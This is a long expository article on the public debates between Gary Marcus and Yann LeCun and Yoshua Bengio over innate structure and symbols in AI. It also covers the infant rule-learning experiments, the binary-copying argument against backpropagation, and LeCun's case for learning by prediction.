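# Innate structure or learning: the public debates on the route to general AI, 2017 to 2019

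## What was debated, by whom, and what "innate" means

The innateness debates in artificial intelligence were two public events, in New York in October 2017 and in Montreal in December 2019, about what it would take to build a machine with the general intelligence of a person. Gary Marcus, a cognitive psychologist, spoke at both and held that such a machine needs a good deal of structure before it starts to learn, including some machinery for handling symbols. His opponents were Yann LeCun in New York and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal, two pioneers of deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. LeCun held that general learning mechanisms would produce most of the machine's intelligence. Bengio thought that deep learning still lacked reasoning and an understanding of causes, and that researchers should extend it to include them.

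### The two debates

The NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness announced the first debate, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, for the evening of 5 October 2017 at New York University's law school. The philosopher David Chalmers, who directed the Center with Ned Block, moderated. The debaters were LeCun, who worked at both NYU and Facebook's AI research group, and Marcus, an NYU psychologist who had founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber bought in 2016.

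The second debate, more loosely titled *The Best Way Forward For AI*, took place on 23 December 2019 at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. Vincent Boucher of Montreal.AI, the organiser, moderated it. Pressenza's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus on the best way forward for AI* announced it as a sequel, meant to show where the two men agreed and disagreed. According to Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus later said that he and Bengio had discussed whether big data and deep learning alone are enough to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning ability across the range of tasks that people can do.

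The argument ran on between the two evenings and for some weeks after the second:

- **5 October 2017:** LeCun and Marcus debate at NYU.
- **January 2018:** Marcus publishes *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, and Han (2018), in *Gary Marcus' Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash*, reports the reaction.
- **2 February 2018:** LeCun and the Stanford professor Christopher Manning discuss which assumptions to build into networks, an event that Stanford AI Lab's *Deep Learning, Structure and Innate Priors* (2018) describes.
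- **Late November 2018:** Marcus and LeCun quarrel on Twitter, with other well-known researchers joining in, as The Next Web's *World-renowned AI experts duke it out on Twitter* records.
- **5 December 2018:** Marcus sets out his side in an essay for Nautilus, *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018).
- **2019:** The quarrel lasts all year, by the account of *A Smoldering Conflict Flares*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.
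- **11 December 2019:** Bengio gives a talk at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, on taking deep learning from fast intuition to slow deliberate thought.
- **23 December 2019:** Bengio and Marcus debate at Mila.
- **26 December 2019 to 1 January 2020:** Marcus posts three follow-ups, and Bengio posts a response and a definition of deep learning.
- **February 2020:** Marcus publishes a long paper, *The Next Decade in AI*.
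- **23 December 2020:** Marcus moderates a second Montreal.AI event, this time with 16 panellists.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units. Each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by an adjustable weight, combines them and passes on the result. Before training, neither the weights nor the outputs are useful. Rothschild (2026), in *The New Associationism*, describes the usual way to improve the weights. Suppose the task is to tell pictures of cats from other pictures, and someone has labelled a large set of examples. The network produces an answer for an example, and a loss function measures how far that answer is from the label. An algorithm called backpropagation then calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the loss. The program nudges all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss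 and repeats the process many times, a procedure called gradient descent. A program can also create labels without people, for example by hiding a word in a text and using that word as the correct answer.

The goal is generalization, which means giving good answers on inputs that were not among the training examples. *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020) gives a small example of why this is hard. A network is trained to return four-digit binary numbers unchanged, using 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100 as examples. It then correctly copies 1110 and 1100, which it has not seen before, but typically answers 1110 when given 1111.

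Every training number ended in 0, so "copy all four digits" and "copy three digits and write 0" fit the examples equally well. People apply the first rule, but this type of network applies the second. An inductive bias is an assumption that makes a learner favor some generalizations over others that fit the data equally well. Machine-learning researchers often use the word "prior" for much the same thing. The four examples could not have supplied the preference for one rule over the other, and the debates were about where such preferences come from.

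### Nativists and empiricists

Psychologists and philosophers had long argued about how much of the human mind is innate. Nativists hold that the mind starts with a great deal of machinery for particular domains, such as language or physical objects, while empiricists hold that it relies mainly on general learning mechanisms. On the nativist side, Plato described a slave boy who showed knowledge of geometry that nobody had taught him. On the empiricist side, John Locke compared the newborn mind to white paper on which experience writes.

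Among modern nativists, Noam Chomsky argued that children could not acquire language as reliably as they do unless they were born with a "language acquisition device". Elizabeth Spelke, who studies infants, argues that children start with at least six systems of core knowledge, including systems for objects, agents and number, and use them to learn the rest. On the other side, Jeffrey Elman, Elizabeth Bates and four colleagues argued in their 1996 book *Rethinking Innateness* that genes shape the brain's architecture, while specific knowledge, such as the rules of grammar, develops as that architecture responds to its surroundings.

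These camps are closer than their labels suggest. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, points out that Chomsky's device is a mechanism for learning, and Rothschild notes that Spelke also treats learning as central to children's development. Marcus places Elman and Bates near the "blank slate", which seems a little unfair, since their book gives genes a large part in the brain's architecture. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) goes further and rejects the idea that any innate disposition counts against empiricism. It holds that both traditions assume innate dispositions but differ over which ones.

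Marcus cites a survey that found more than two dozen uses of the word "innate", and he uses it to mean acquired independently of learning. For a machine, that covers whatever the programmers put in place before training. He also rejects the reply that nothing is innate because evolution is learning on a longer timescale. He argues that if "learning" covers every change over time, then Locke and Chomsky no longer disagree about anything, and rock formations are the product of learning too. This seems right, because even if we call evolution learning, an engineer still has to decide what to put into the machine before training.

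One can also answer the question for machines and leave it open for people. An engineer might succeed with a nearly blank network even if infants are born with extensive core knowledge, or might find it easier to build in something that infants learn. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* argues that AI bears on the old dispute only if machines learn the way humans do. Rothschild treats AI as a provisional model of human learning, but still thinks its success gives little support to the claim that most human learning is domain-general.

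### A dispute about amounts

In his 2018 paper, which grew partly out of the NYU debate, Marcus offered a formula to make the disagreement more precise:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. In the four-digit example, *a* is gradient descent and the layered network it adjusts, *r* is the decision to give each binary digit its own input unit, *k* is nothing, and *e* is the four training numbers. Marcus writes that a true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* at some bare minimum, perhaps a single operation for adjusting weights. He ascribes roughly this view to LeCun. When Chalmers pressed LeCun at NYU, LeCun said that none of the ten candidates on Marcus's list had to be innate.

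The formula works better as a checklist than as an equation. It replaces the yes-or-no question of whether anything is innate with several questions of degree, some of which already have partial answers. Nobody can calculate with it, because Marcus does not specify *f*, the four quantities have no units, and he assigns one component of DeepMind's Go programs, a search through possible moves, to both *a* and *r*.

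For *a*, that answer comes from the no-free-lunch theorem, which Marcus cites from a 1996 paper by David Wolpert. Roughly, the theorem holds that, averaged over every rule the world might follow, no learning algorithm does better than any other on cases it has not seen. In the four-digit example, the network saw 4 of the 16 possible inputs, leaving 12 unseen. For each of those 12, the last digit of the output could be 0 or 1, so 2¹², or 4,096, possible rules for that digit agree with the training data. Exactly half of these rules give a 1 for the input 1111, and the other half give a 0. A learner with no preference among the rules can therefore only guess at random. Training it on 1101 and 1001 first would not help, because the remaining rules would still split evenly over 1111. A learner needs an inductive bias to do more than memorize its training examples.

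So *a* cannot be zero. Marcus cites a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman and colleagues for a similar conclusion about *r*. In practice, people choose every network's number of layers, learning rule, learning rate and what its inputs stand for before training begins.

The theorem does not establish nativism. It gives equal weight to every conceivable rule, and nearly all of those have no pattern. The actual world is far more regular, so a weak and very general preference, such as expecting similar inputs to have similar outputs, may help a learner a great deal. The theorem rules out a complete blank slate, which no network designer could defend anyway, but it does not show whether a learner needs an innate notion of physical objects.

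Even in the announcement for the NYU debate, the two sides differed by degree. LeCun's side held that general learning mechanisms would play "the most important role", and Marcus's side that AI needs "much more" domain-specific machinery. Both men also admired convolution, a piece of built-in structure that LeCun brought into neural networks in the late 1980s. It applies one small pattern detector at every position in an image, so that the network can recognise an object wherever it appears. (Sharing one rule across all four positions would also fix the four-digit network, which would learn from the first three digits to copy a 1 and would then copy it in the last.) By Marcus's account, Bengio said in Montreal that convolution was acceptable because it takes only "three lines of code", but worried about adding many more priors, especially any that would take more than a few bits of information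 to specify.

Lines of code may not be the best measure of how much innate structure a system has. Convolution takes very little code but excludes an enormous number of rules that a network might otherwise have learned. Marcus replied that designers should not worry about the number of bits, since computers have plenty of memory, and should ask which set of priors best prepares a system to learn. This shifts the argument from the amount of innate structure to the kind. He observes that few of the priors in ordinary networks are conceptual. They fix the number of layers and the pattern of connections, but do not include, for instance, the idea that an object still exists when something hides it.

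### Three questions that ran together

The speakers disagreed about whether structure must be built in, whether it must be symbolic, and how far off general intelligence is. A person can answer any one of these questions without settling the others.

The NYU debate was officially about built-in structure, but symbols came into it because Marcus wanted both. As he defines it, symbol manipulation requires variables, particular instances, bindings that tie the two together, and operations that apply to every value a variable can take. The formula y = x + 2, for example, works for any number, including numbers nobody has ever put into it. Convolution is built in but not symbolic in this sense, while the move search in DeepMind's Go programs is built in and, on Marcus's description, symbolic. A network might also acquire operations over variables during training, and these would be symbolic without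 being innate. Marcus's wording in Nautilus allows for this, since he asks whether the finished system contains parts that implement symbol manipulation, whatever the whole is called.

How much must be innate is also a separate question from how far off general intelligence is. Han reports that Hinton, LeCun and Bengio agreed at a Montreal conference in October 2017, the same month as the NYU debate, that deep learning research was no longer advancing rapidly. Researchers could evidently doubt the need for innate machinery and still expect slow progress. The goal also shifted, and by 2020 Marcus was writing about "robust" intelligence, meaning intelligence that applies knowledge as reliably as an ordinary adult does, which he presented as a more modest goal than AGI.

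When people confuse these questions, they mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. A Go program that reaches superhuman strength without studying human games shows how much a program can learn from experience within that game, but it provides little evidence about symbols if the program includes a symbolic search. A network's failure at a reasoning problem is some evidence that general intelligence has not yet been achieved, but it does not show that the missing part has to be innate.

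By the time of the Montreal debate, some of the disagreement was about words. Smith (2020), in *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI*, reported common ground on hybrid systems, which combine deep learning with other methods, and differences over terminology and the history of the field. The meaning of "deep learning" mattered in particular. Bengio himself thought that the networks of 2015 needed extending, and a good part of what Marcus was asking for might count as deep learning if the term covers whatever researchers can train in broadly the same way.

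## Marcus's case for built-in structure and symbols

Marcus brought to the NYU debate a list of ten elements that he thought would be important for AI and might have to be innate. He describes it as roughly a combination of two other lists, one of basic computational tools from *The Algebraic Mind*, his 2001 book on how minds and neural networks might represent rules, and one from Spelke's research on infants. He does not give the source of each element, but *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (Marcus, 2018) describes in general terms what came from each. The ideas from his book concern variables, symbols and the difference between kinds and individuals, while those from Spelke concern notions such as space, time and objects. This description is enough to match six of the ten elements to a source with some confidence.

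| Element | What it would give a machine | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| Representations of objects | A view of a scene as separate things, beyond a field of colours | Spelke |
| Structured, algebraic representations | Large expressions that contain smaller ones, as a sentence contains clauses | *The Algebraic Mind* |
| Operations over variables | Rules that apply to every value, including new ones | *The Algebraic Mind* |
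| A type-token distinction | The difference between dogs in general and this particular dog | *The Algebraic Mind* |
| Sets, locations, paths, trajectories, obstacles and enduring individuals | A record of which things exist, where they are and how they can move | Mostly Spelke |
| Affordances of objects | A sense of what one can do with a thing, such as sit on it | Unclear |
| Spatiotemporal contiguity | The expectation that things move along connected paths | Spelke |
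| Causality | The difference between what produces an event and what merely accompanies it | Unclear |
| Translational invariance | Recognition of the same object anywhere in view | Unclear |
| Cost-benefit analysis | A way to weigh what an action gains against what it costs | Unclear |

Most of these are ways of representing the world (the *r* in Marcus's formula) rather than facts about it. A machine with a built-in notion of causality would still have to learn that germs cause disease, so the list is more modest than it may look. Marcus called it preliminary and later thought it too short, because it left out time and the ability to infer other people's intentions. The psychologist Steven Pinker had proposed a much longer list for humans, including kinship, contamination and mating, and Marcus accepts that a machine could do without some of those.

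LeCun said that none of the ten items had to be innate, but one of them, translational invariance, is what his own convolution builds into a network. Marcus quotes LeCun's 1989 paper on the subject, which concluded that generalization improves as the amount of built-in knowledge increases. LeCun's two statements are compatible if convolution greatly reduces the training needed without being strictly necessary. It is much easier to show that a built-in element makes learning faster than to show that no machine could learn without it.

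### Evidence from biology, and the reply about evolution

Marcus starts from the claim that animals, including people, are born with a good deal of built-in machinery. More than 90 per cent of human genes are active in the developing brain, a significant number of them selectively. Cells divide, specialise, migrate and grow connections to form a first draft of the brain before experience can shape it much. The basic structure of a newborn's brain forms even when neurons cannot pass signals across synapses. Marcus calls this process prewiring and later changes through experience rewiring, and he thinks the evidence for both is overwhelming.

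He also cites studies of behaviour. Some animals walk and avoid obstacles within moments of birth, and newly hatched chicks seem to recognise faces and to tell the movement of living things from other movement. Newborn humans distinguish speech from closely matched artificial sounds. A 2017 study reported that fetuses late in pregnancy distinguish upright faces from inverted ones. Deaf children can invent a language with no one to copy.

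The studies of behaviour are better evidence than the figure about genes. Genes could equally be building a general learning device, and Elman and Bates would have agreed that genes shape the brain's architecture. An empiricist would find it harder to explain how a chick picks out the movement of living things soon after hatching. Marcus admits that nobody knows exactly what people are born with, or how much of it serves only one domain. He also says that whether a machine needs anything similar is an open empirical question, and that he knows of no systematic search for the kinds of innate knowledge that help across many tasks.

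Marcus gives a reason why an animal might be born with something it could have learned. A baby ibex on a cliff could fall if it had to learn by trial and error how to place its feet. Similarly, a robot could learn to walk, but its owner might prefer one that can already walk when it leaves the factory. This argument seems persuasive for robots, but it is weaker for a program that trains on text or in a simulation, where mistakes do little harm.

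Marcus calls the reply that evolution is itself a form of learning one of the weakest he has heard. He objects that it stretches the word "learning", and that evolution is a way of building machines with prior knowledge, not an alternative to it. Each animal starts with the results of evolution. An AI system that started with nothing would have to repeat much of that history by itself, which he thinks may be downright foolish.

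A better version of the reply is that if a blind process found useful structure for animals, engineers could let a program search for it instead of designing it by hand. Marcus leaves room for this, since he counts simulated evolution among the ways of building knowledge in. One could also compare training a very large network to evolution instead of childhood, so that the trained network corresponds to the newborn. Marcus could then be right about what a newborn needs but wrong to expect engineers to supply it.

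### The experiment on seven-month-olds

Marcus's best-known evidence about infants comes from three experiments that he and three colleagues published in *Science* in 1999. The experiments tested whether infants could learn an abstract rule and apply it to words they had never heard. Each involved 16 infants about seven months old, who listened for about two minutes to three-word "sentences" of synthesized nonsense words. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga" and "li na li", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti" and "li na na".

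The researchers then played 12 test sentences made entirely of new words, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Half followed the pattern the infant already knew, and half followed the other one. A light flashed beside the loudspeaker, and the sentence repeated until the infant looked away for two seconds or until 15 seconds had passed. The researchers expected infants who had noticed the pattern to look longer when a sentence broke it.

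Because all the test words were new, the infants could not succeed by remembering which word tended to follow which. They might still have remembered a sequence of sound features, such as a voiced consonant (like *b*), an unvoiced one (like *p*) and another voiced one. Experiment 2 therefore used training words that did not vary in the features that distinguished the test words. The infants might also have merely noticed doubled words, which ABB sentences contain and ABA sentences do not, so Experiment 3 compared AAB with ABB, which both contain a doubled word.

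| Experiment | Patterns | Mean looking time, familiar pattern | Mean looking time, unfamiliar pattern | Infants who looked longer at the unfamiliar pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ABA and ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| 2 (sound features controlled) | ABA and ABB | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 |
| 3 (doubling in both patterns) | AAB and ABB | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 |

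Marcus and his colleagues concluded that infants can extract rules such as "the first item is the same as the third" and apply them to any word. They proposed that infants have at least two learning tools, a statistical one that tracks how often things occur together and another that handles variables.

The experiments do not show that the second tool is innate, because seven-month-olds have already heard a great deal of speech. Marcus also cites a 2012 study by Judit Gervain and colleagues, which bears more directly on innateness because it found that newborns could do something similar. The ability is not confined to language. In *Dog is a dog is a dog*, Saffran, Pollak and colleagues (2006) found that seven-month-olds also generalize these patterns when the elements are pictures of dogs and cats. This is a problem for the view that infants have a rule-learner specifically for language,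 but it suits Marcus's purposes in AI, because he wanted machines to handle variables in every domain.

These results warrant caution because the samples were small and the effect seems to depend on the materials. Marcus and two other colleagues reported in 2007 that infants of the same age failed to learn such patterns from sequences of tones. Psychologists still do not understand well when infants succeed.

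### The connectionist replies

Connectionists, who explain the mind by means of neural networks, responded quickly. Marcus (2003), in *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, counts at least nine models of the infant results in less than a year. James McClelland, a leading connectionist, and his colleague David Plaut argued in 1999 that the results gave no support to rules over statistical learning. They agreed that a network generalizes to a new input only if that input activates some of the units that were active in training. But this overlap does not have to exist in the raw sound, they said, because it can arise in internal representations that the network has learned. They suggested several ways in which this might happen:

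- **Loudness:** If some syllables were louder than others, an AAB sentence could be loud-loud-soft in training and in the test, and an infant could learn that sequence without any rule. The same would work if the ear registered only whether each syllable was louder or softer than its neighbour.
- **Sameness:** The infant's perceptual system might already register whether a sound is the same as the one before. AAB then becomes "same, different" and ABB becomes "different, same", which a statistical learner could easily tell apart.
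- **Learning during the test:** A network that goes on learning while it hears the new words might come to represent them in the same way as the old ones.

Marcus answered that none of these objections was plausible. He accepted the point about overlap but argued that people often generalize to items that share nothing relevant with earlier ones, so networks that depend on overlap are the wrong models for those tasks. As for learning during the test, he and his colleagues had already noted that the model relies on examples of acceptable sentences in the new vocabulary, which the infants did not get.

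The two sides were closer on the proposal about sameness than they sounded. To notice that two new words are the same, a system must store one and compare the other with it. Marcus and his colleagues had argued that this already goes beyond most neural network models of language, and they regarded it as part of following an algebraic rule. McClelland and Plaut regarded it as ordinary perception, which supplies material for statistical learning. Both accounts need a mechanism that can compare any two sounds. The experiments did not test where this mechanism comes from, although its origin matters most for the question of innateness.

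Marcus also denied that he was attacking neural networks in general. He and his colleagues had written that they wanted to find out what properties the right sort of network must have. One popular design, a network by Elman that learns to predict the next word of a sentence, failed when he tried it on the infants' task.

### Why the network never learns to copy the last digit

The reason for that failure is easiest to see in the task of copying four-digit binary numbers (the identity function, f(x) = x), which Marcus has used since the 1990s. In 1997 he trained small networks only on even numbers, which end in 0, so the unit for the last digit was never on. Marcus reports that they failed on every odd number. Adding more layers or more hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, did not help. Marcus concluded in *Rethinking eliminative connectionism* (1998) that the popular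 networks of the time could not extend a universal rule beyond the space of their training examples.

The formula for changing the weights shows why. Take the simplest possible case, in which four input units connect directly to four output units. Each output is the sum of the inputs multiplied by their weights. After each example, gradient descent changes the weight of a connection by

Δw = η × (t − y) × x

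where *x* is the value of the input unit at one end of the connection, *y* is the value of the output unit at the other end, *t* is the value that this output should have had, and *η* is the learning rate, which sets the size of the change. Suppose that all the weights start at 0, that *η* is 1, and that the training numbers are 0010, 1000, 1010 and 0100:

1. For 0010, the third output should be 1 but is 0, so *t* − *y* is 1. Only the third input is on. The weight from the third input to the third output therefore rises from 0 to 1, and no other weight changes.
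2. For 1000, the weight from the first input to the first output rises to 1 in the same way.
3. For 1010, the network already gives the right answer, so nothing changes.
4. For 0100, the weight from the second input to the second output rises to 1.

The network now copies all four numbers, and it would copy 1110 as well. But the weight from the fourth input to the fourth output is still 0, so the network turns 1111 into 1110.

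Marcus attributes this to two properties of the formula. The first, which he calls input independence, is that the change in a weight is a multiple of *x*, so the connections from an input that is always 0 never change. The second, output independence, is that the change depends on the error at a single output unit, so the success of the first three outputs has no effect on the weights leading to the fourth. Since the fourth output should be 0 in every training example, training can only push it towards 0, and small random starting weights would make little difference.

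With a hidden layer, the outputs affect one another a little because they share the hidden units and training on the first three digits changes what those units respond to. But the fourth output still needs its own weights from the hidden units, and its target is always 0.

Marcus also tested whether the network failed only because its fourth input had never been on in training. He used a network with an extra input that switched between copying a number and inverting it (so that 1110 becomes 0001), and trained it to invert all 16 numbers but copy only the even ones. The fourth input was now on in half of the inversion examples, but the network still could not copy 1111.

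Marcus found the same thing with words when he trained Elman's network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily", with a separate unit for each word. People who have read these sentences will complete "a blicket is a" with "blicket", but the network did not. Training it first on other sentences that contained "blicket" made no difference.

Elman replied that networks can spread each word over many shared units instead of using one unit per word. Marcus answered that this creates a new problem when the network has to represent several words at once, as it must when several continuations are possible. If the codes for four words are 1010, 1100, 0011 and 0101, then the first and last together switch on all four units, and so do the middle two. The network therefore cannot distinguish the two pairs. Shared units also don't help when a new word differs from the training words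 in a feature that never varied during training, as in the second infant experiment.

The last digit is never 1 in the training data, so it is reasonable to predict that it never will be, and none of this means that backpropagation is mathematically faulty. People sometimes generalize just as narrowly. In a 1996 experiment, Zoubin Ghahramani and colleagues secretly altered the feedback that people received when they pointed at one or two targets with a computer mouse. People corrected their aim near those targets, but the correction faded with distance. Marcus accepts that networks like his may be good models of such tasks, but his argument concerns tasks where people freely extend a rule from a few examples.

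### Variables, bindings and operations

A network can avoid the problem if one input unit holds a whole number, such as 2, 12 or 15, and a single weight connects it to one output unit. Training on even numbers moves the weight to 1, and the network then copies 15 as well as 12. But this network can learn only rules of the form f(x) = mx + b. It could not learn a telephone directory, and it is hard to see how it would add "-ing" to a verb.

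A computer solves the problem differently. It stores a number in a register, a row of cells that each hold one binary digit, and its copy instruction does the same thing to every cell, so it works on 1111 even if it has never copied that number before. Marcus suspected that the brain also has registers and a stock of basic instructions, although he admitted that scientists were far from identifying those instructions.

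Both designs manipulate symbols in Marcus's sense, since they have variables, instances, bindings and operations that apply to every instance. For example, the rule "add -ing to the stem" works for "walk" and equally well for "outgorbachev", a verb Marcus made up.

A list of memorized pairs does not qualify, because it provides no answer for cases that are not on it. For an account of the mind, Marcus also requires that the system be able to work out relations between variables from examples, which ordinary software does not do.

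Neural networks can satisfy this definition. The network with a single weight does, and Marcus says that any network whose weights copy every digit correctly implements an algebraic rule. He objected to what he called eliminative connectionism, the attempt to explain thought without symbols. His position is hard to refute because if someone builds a network that copies 1111, he can reply that the network manipulates symbols. But he does make a testable claim about standard networks, that training with backpropagation will not produce such rules from examples that leave some units untrained.

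### Why he wanted hybrids

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus argues that much useful knowledge is abstract and that symbol manipulation is the only machinery known to handle abstract knowledge reliably. For example, if a bottle of liquid breaks, some of the liquid will probably escape, whatever the bottle's size or the drink inside. But he calls symbols only a partial solution, because operations over variables don't provide a way to learn, and programmers usually write those operations. Purely symbolic systems had also often been brittle, though he points out that researchers built most of them when they had far less data and computing power. Deep learning is good at learning from large amounts of data, especially in perception, so he wanted to combine it with symbol manipulation.

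Marcus had long held this view. In 1992 he, Pinker and others proposed that children form the English past tense with a rule for regular verbs ("add -ed") and something like a neural network for irregular ones. His main commercial example is Google Search, which in 2020 combined neural networks with a large store of symbolic facts, and he also classed DeepMind's Go programs as hybrids. These examples show that combinations can work well, but not that a reliable system has to be one. The phrase "the only machinery known" refers only to what researchers had found by 2020.

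*Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which he wrote in the months after the NYU debate, sets out the complaints behind this proposal. It lists ten concerns and qualifies nine of them with the words "thus far". Six of them bear directly on structure and symbols:

- **Need for data:** Tell someone that a "schmister" is a sister between the ages of 10 and 21, and they can say at once whether they have one. Deep learning had no way to learn from a definition and worked best with thousands or even billions of examples.
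- **Poor transfer:** People credited a DeepMind program with discovering that it could tunnel through the wall in the video game Breakout. But researchers at the company Vicarious found that a newer DeepMind program failed when they moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall in the middle of the screen. Marcus concluded that such programs had no real concept of a wall.
- **Flat representations:** Most language models treated a sentence as a sequence of words, with no direct representation of one clause inside another.
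- **Weak inference:** Systems could find an answer that was stated in a text but struggled to combine several sentences or to add background knowledge.
- **Neglect of prior knowledge:** Researchers trained one network to learn about falling towers of blocks from pixels alone, although anyone could have looked up Newton's laws.
- **Correlation without causes:** A network can easily learn that taller children know more words, but it has no built-in way to represent that growing up explains both.

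The other four concerns are that networks are opaque, depend on a stable world, are easy to fool and are difficult to engineer with. Marcus sees many of these weaknesses as the copying problem on a larger scale, since networks do well on inputs similar to their training examples and badly on less similar ones. He cites a test in which Robin Jia and Percy Liang added a distracting sentence to passages given to 16 question-answering models. The models' average accuracy fell from 75 to 36 per cent.

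Some of the ten concerns support his case better than others. The copying argument is about the learning rule, and it holds for any network of that type, however large. The results on video games and reading passages describe what particular systems could do in 2017. They fit his explanation, but also the view that those systems needed broader training.

Marcus thought researchers should keep using deep learning as one tool among several. He compared it to a power screwdriver, which is an excellent tool for someone who also owns a hammer and a wrench. He recommended hybrid systems, closer study of how children think, and harder tests, such as answering open-ended questions about any video. LeCun favoured training networks without human labels by having them predict the next frame of a video. Marcus thought this useful, but he expected it to produce another system that needed large amounts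 of data and lacked explicit variables.

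## The case for learning the structure: LeCun, Sutton and the game programs

LeCun replied to Marcus mainly by proposing another way to get the same abilities. He wanted machines to learn how the world works by predicting what they would observe, and he expected them to learn concepts such as objects and gravity from that training, without anyone programming them in.

### What LeCun said about innate structure

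By Marcus's account, LeCun denied at NYU that any of the ten elements had to be innate, and he proposed no others. LeCun sounded less absolute in a lecture six weeks later, on 20 November 2017. Vodrahalli (2017), in *The Power and Limits of Deep Learning and AI*, recorded him asking how much prior structure animals need in order to learn. LeCun called this the old debate about nature and nurture and moved on without answering it. He also said that a network for images, text or sound needs some structure in its layers, such as convolution. Vodrahalli's notes do not mention the ten elements, so they neither confirm nor contradict Marcus's account.

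Other remarks by LeCun make Marcus's account believable. Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) quotes a Financial Times interview in which LeCun recalled reading, as a student in the 1980s, a debate between Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget. He thought Chomsky had to be wrong because "we learn everything". But according to the newspaper's summary, even Piaget allowed for some built-in structure, and in practice so did LeCun. In *Yann LeCun*, a 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said the open question about reasoning was how much prior structure a network needs for something like human reasoning to emerge from learning.

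LeCun's objection to symbols was more definite. He thought ordinary logic was incompatible with gradient descent, because a logical statement is either true or false and a slight change in a weight usually makes no difference to the error. He also called logical representations brittle. This is an argument against programming logic into the learner, but it doesn't rule out a network that learns to follow rules. LeCun had no doubt that networks could reason, since brains do.

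He also made modest claims for deep learning. During the Twitter quarrel of November 2018, according to The Next Web, he wrote that AI was obviously missing something and that deep learning would be "part of the solution". He defined deep learning as gradient-based learning of non-linear functions, which covers almost anything a program can train by small adjustments, so even Marcus could have accepted the claim.

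### Learning by prediction

LeCun thought of common sense as the ability to fill in blanks, as when a person sees half of a face and pictures the rest. In the 2017 lecture, he called predicting the future the essence of intelligence. He proposed training machines to predict the next part of a video, using the actual footage as the right answer instead of a human label. He later called this self-supervised learning.

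One attraction of the method is the amount of feedback it provides. A label gives a network one fact about an image, and a program that learns by trial and error may get only a score at the end of a game. A video gives a network every detail of the next frame. In 2019 LeCun gave figures for how slowly programs learn from weak feedback. The best trial-and-error programs took about 80 hours to reach a level in Atari games that a person reaches in 15 minutes, and DeepMind's StarCraft program had practised for the equivalent of 200 years. He said that a car that learned to drive this way would have to run off a cliff several times before it learned not to. People need only 20 or 30 hours of practice because they already know what will happen if they turn the wheel.

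Marcus used almost the same example, a baby ibex on a cliff, to argue for innate knowledge. Both he and LeCun thought that an animal or a machine could not learn to avoid cliffs just by falling off them. LeCun thought it could instead learn the physics first by watching. This is plausible for a student driver, who has watched objects fall for years, but not for an ibex, which has to walk soon after birth.

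If a network learns to predict well enough, it may not need built-in notions of objects. Suppose a training video shows a ball rolling behind a box and out the other side. A network that loses track of the ball will wrongly predict an empty floor, while one that keeps some record of it will do better. Training favours the weights that give better predictions, so it should favour something like the "enduring individuals" on Marcus's list. LeCun and Manyika (2026) look back on these hopes in *Learning Abstractions*. LeCun had expected that a system trained on video would discover that the world has three dimensions and that objects move independently.

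The weak point in this argument is that training favours anything that reduces the error. A network might find a shortcut that works for the training videos without representing objects in a way that carries over to new videos. Researchers have since tested video models on simple physics to find out how much they rely on such shortcuts.

Prediction was also technically difficult because most situations have several possible outcomes. A man in a video might turn his head left or right. If training penalizes the network for the squared difference between its prediction and the actual frame, the network does best by predicting the average of all the possible frames, which is a blur. This is much less of a problem with text, because a language has perhaps 100,000 words and the network can give each one a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame.

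LeCun's first hope, in 2017, was adversarial training. One network generates a possible future and a second is trained to distinguish generated futures from real examples, so the first can produce one sharp picture instead of an average. By 2026 he preferred not to predict pixels. In his joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), one network turns the video into an abstract description that leaves out unpredictable details, and another predicts the next description. The designers must stop the first network from giving the same description for everything, which would make prediction trivial. These choices concern how the system learns (*a* in Marcus's formula) and don't give it any facts about objects.

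The results so far are an odd success for LeCun, because self-supervised prediction worked first for text, which had not interested him much. At Stanford in 2018, he called language "sort of an epiphenomenon" of human intelligence, according to foldl.me's *LeCun*. He now says he was surprised by how well simple prediction works for text, and that learning from video turned out to be much harder. Success with text is good evidence that a network can learn a great deal of structure by prediction, but weaker evidence about Marcus's list, because many of its elements concern objects moving in space.

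### A necessary evil or a necessary good

The fullest record of LeCun's views on built-in structure comes from his discussion with Manning on 2 February 2018. Manning, who works on language, wanted networks with more linguistic structure. According to See (2018), who moderated, they agreed that structure was necessary but disagreed about whether this was a good thing.

LeCun called structure a "necessary evil". He argued that any structure involves an assumption that will be wrong for at least some of the data. Structure may also become obsolete, and he guessed that convolutional networks, his best-known invention, could do so within ten years. Manning called structure a "necessary good" because it lets a system learn more from less data and at a higher level of abstraction. He thought that networks for language should be recursive because language itself is recursive, with clauses inside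 clauses.

Manning conceded that researchers had had mixed success with networks that combine words according to the branches of a sentence's grammatical tree. He also discussed a paper in which a network with no such structure learned to produce the trees by turning one sequence of symbols into another. But he thought that the success of simple networks with huge amounts of data had "perverted the field", because it gave researchers little reason to build systems that learn efficiently. He called what the simple networks did "glorified nearest neighbor learning", which means finding the most similar training examples and copying their answers.

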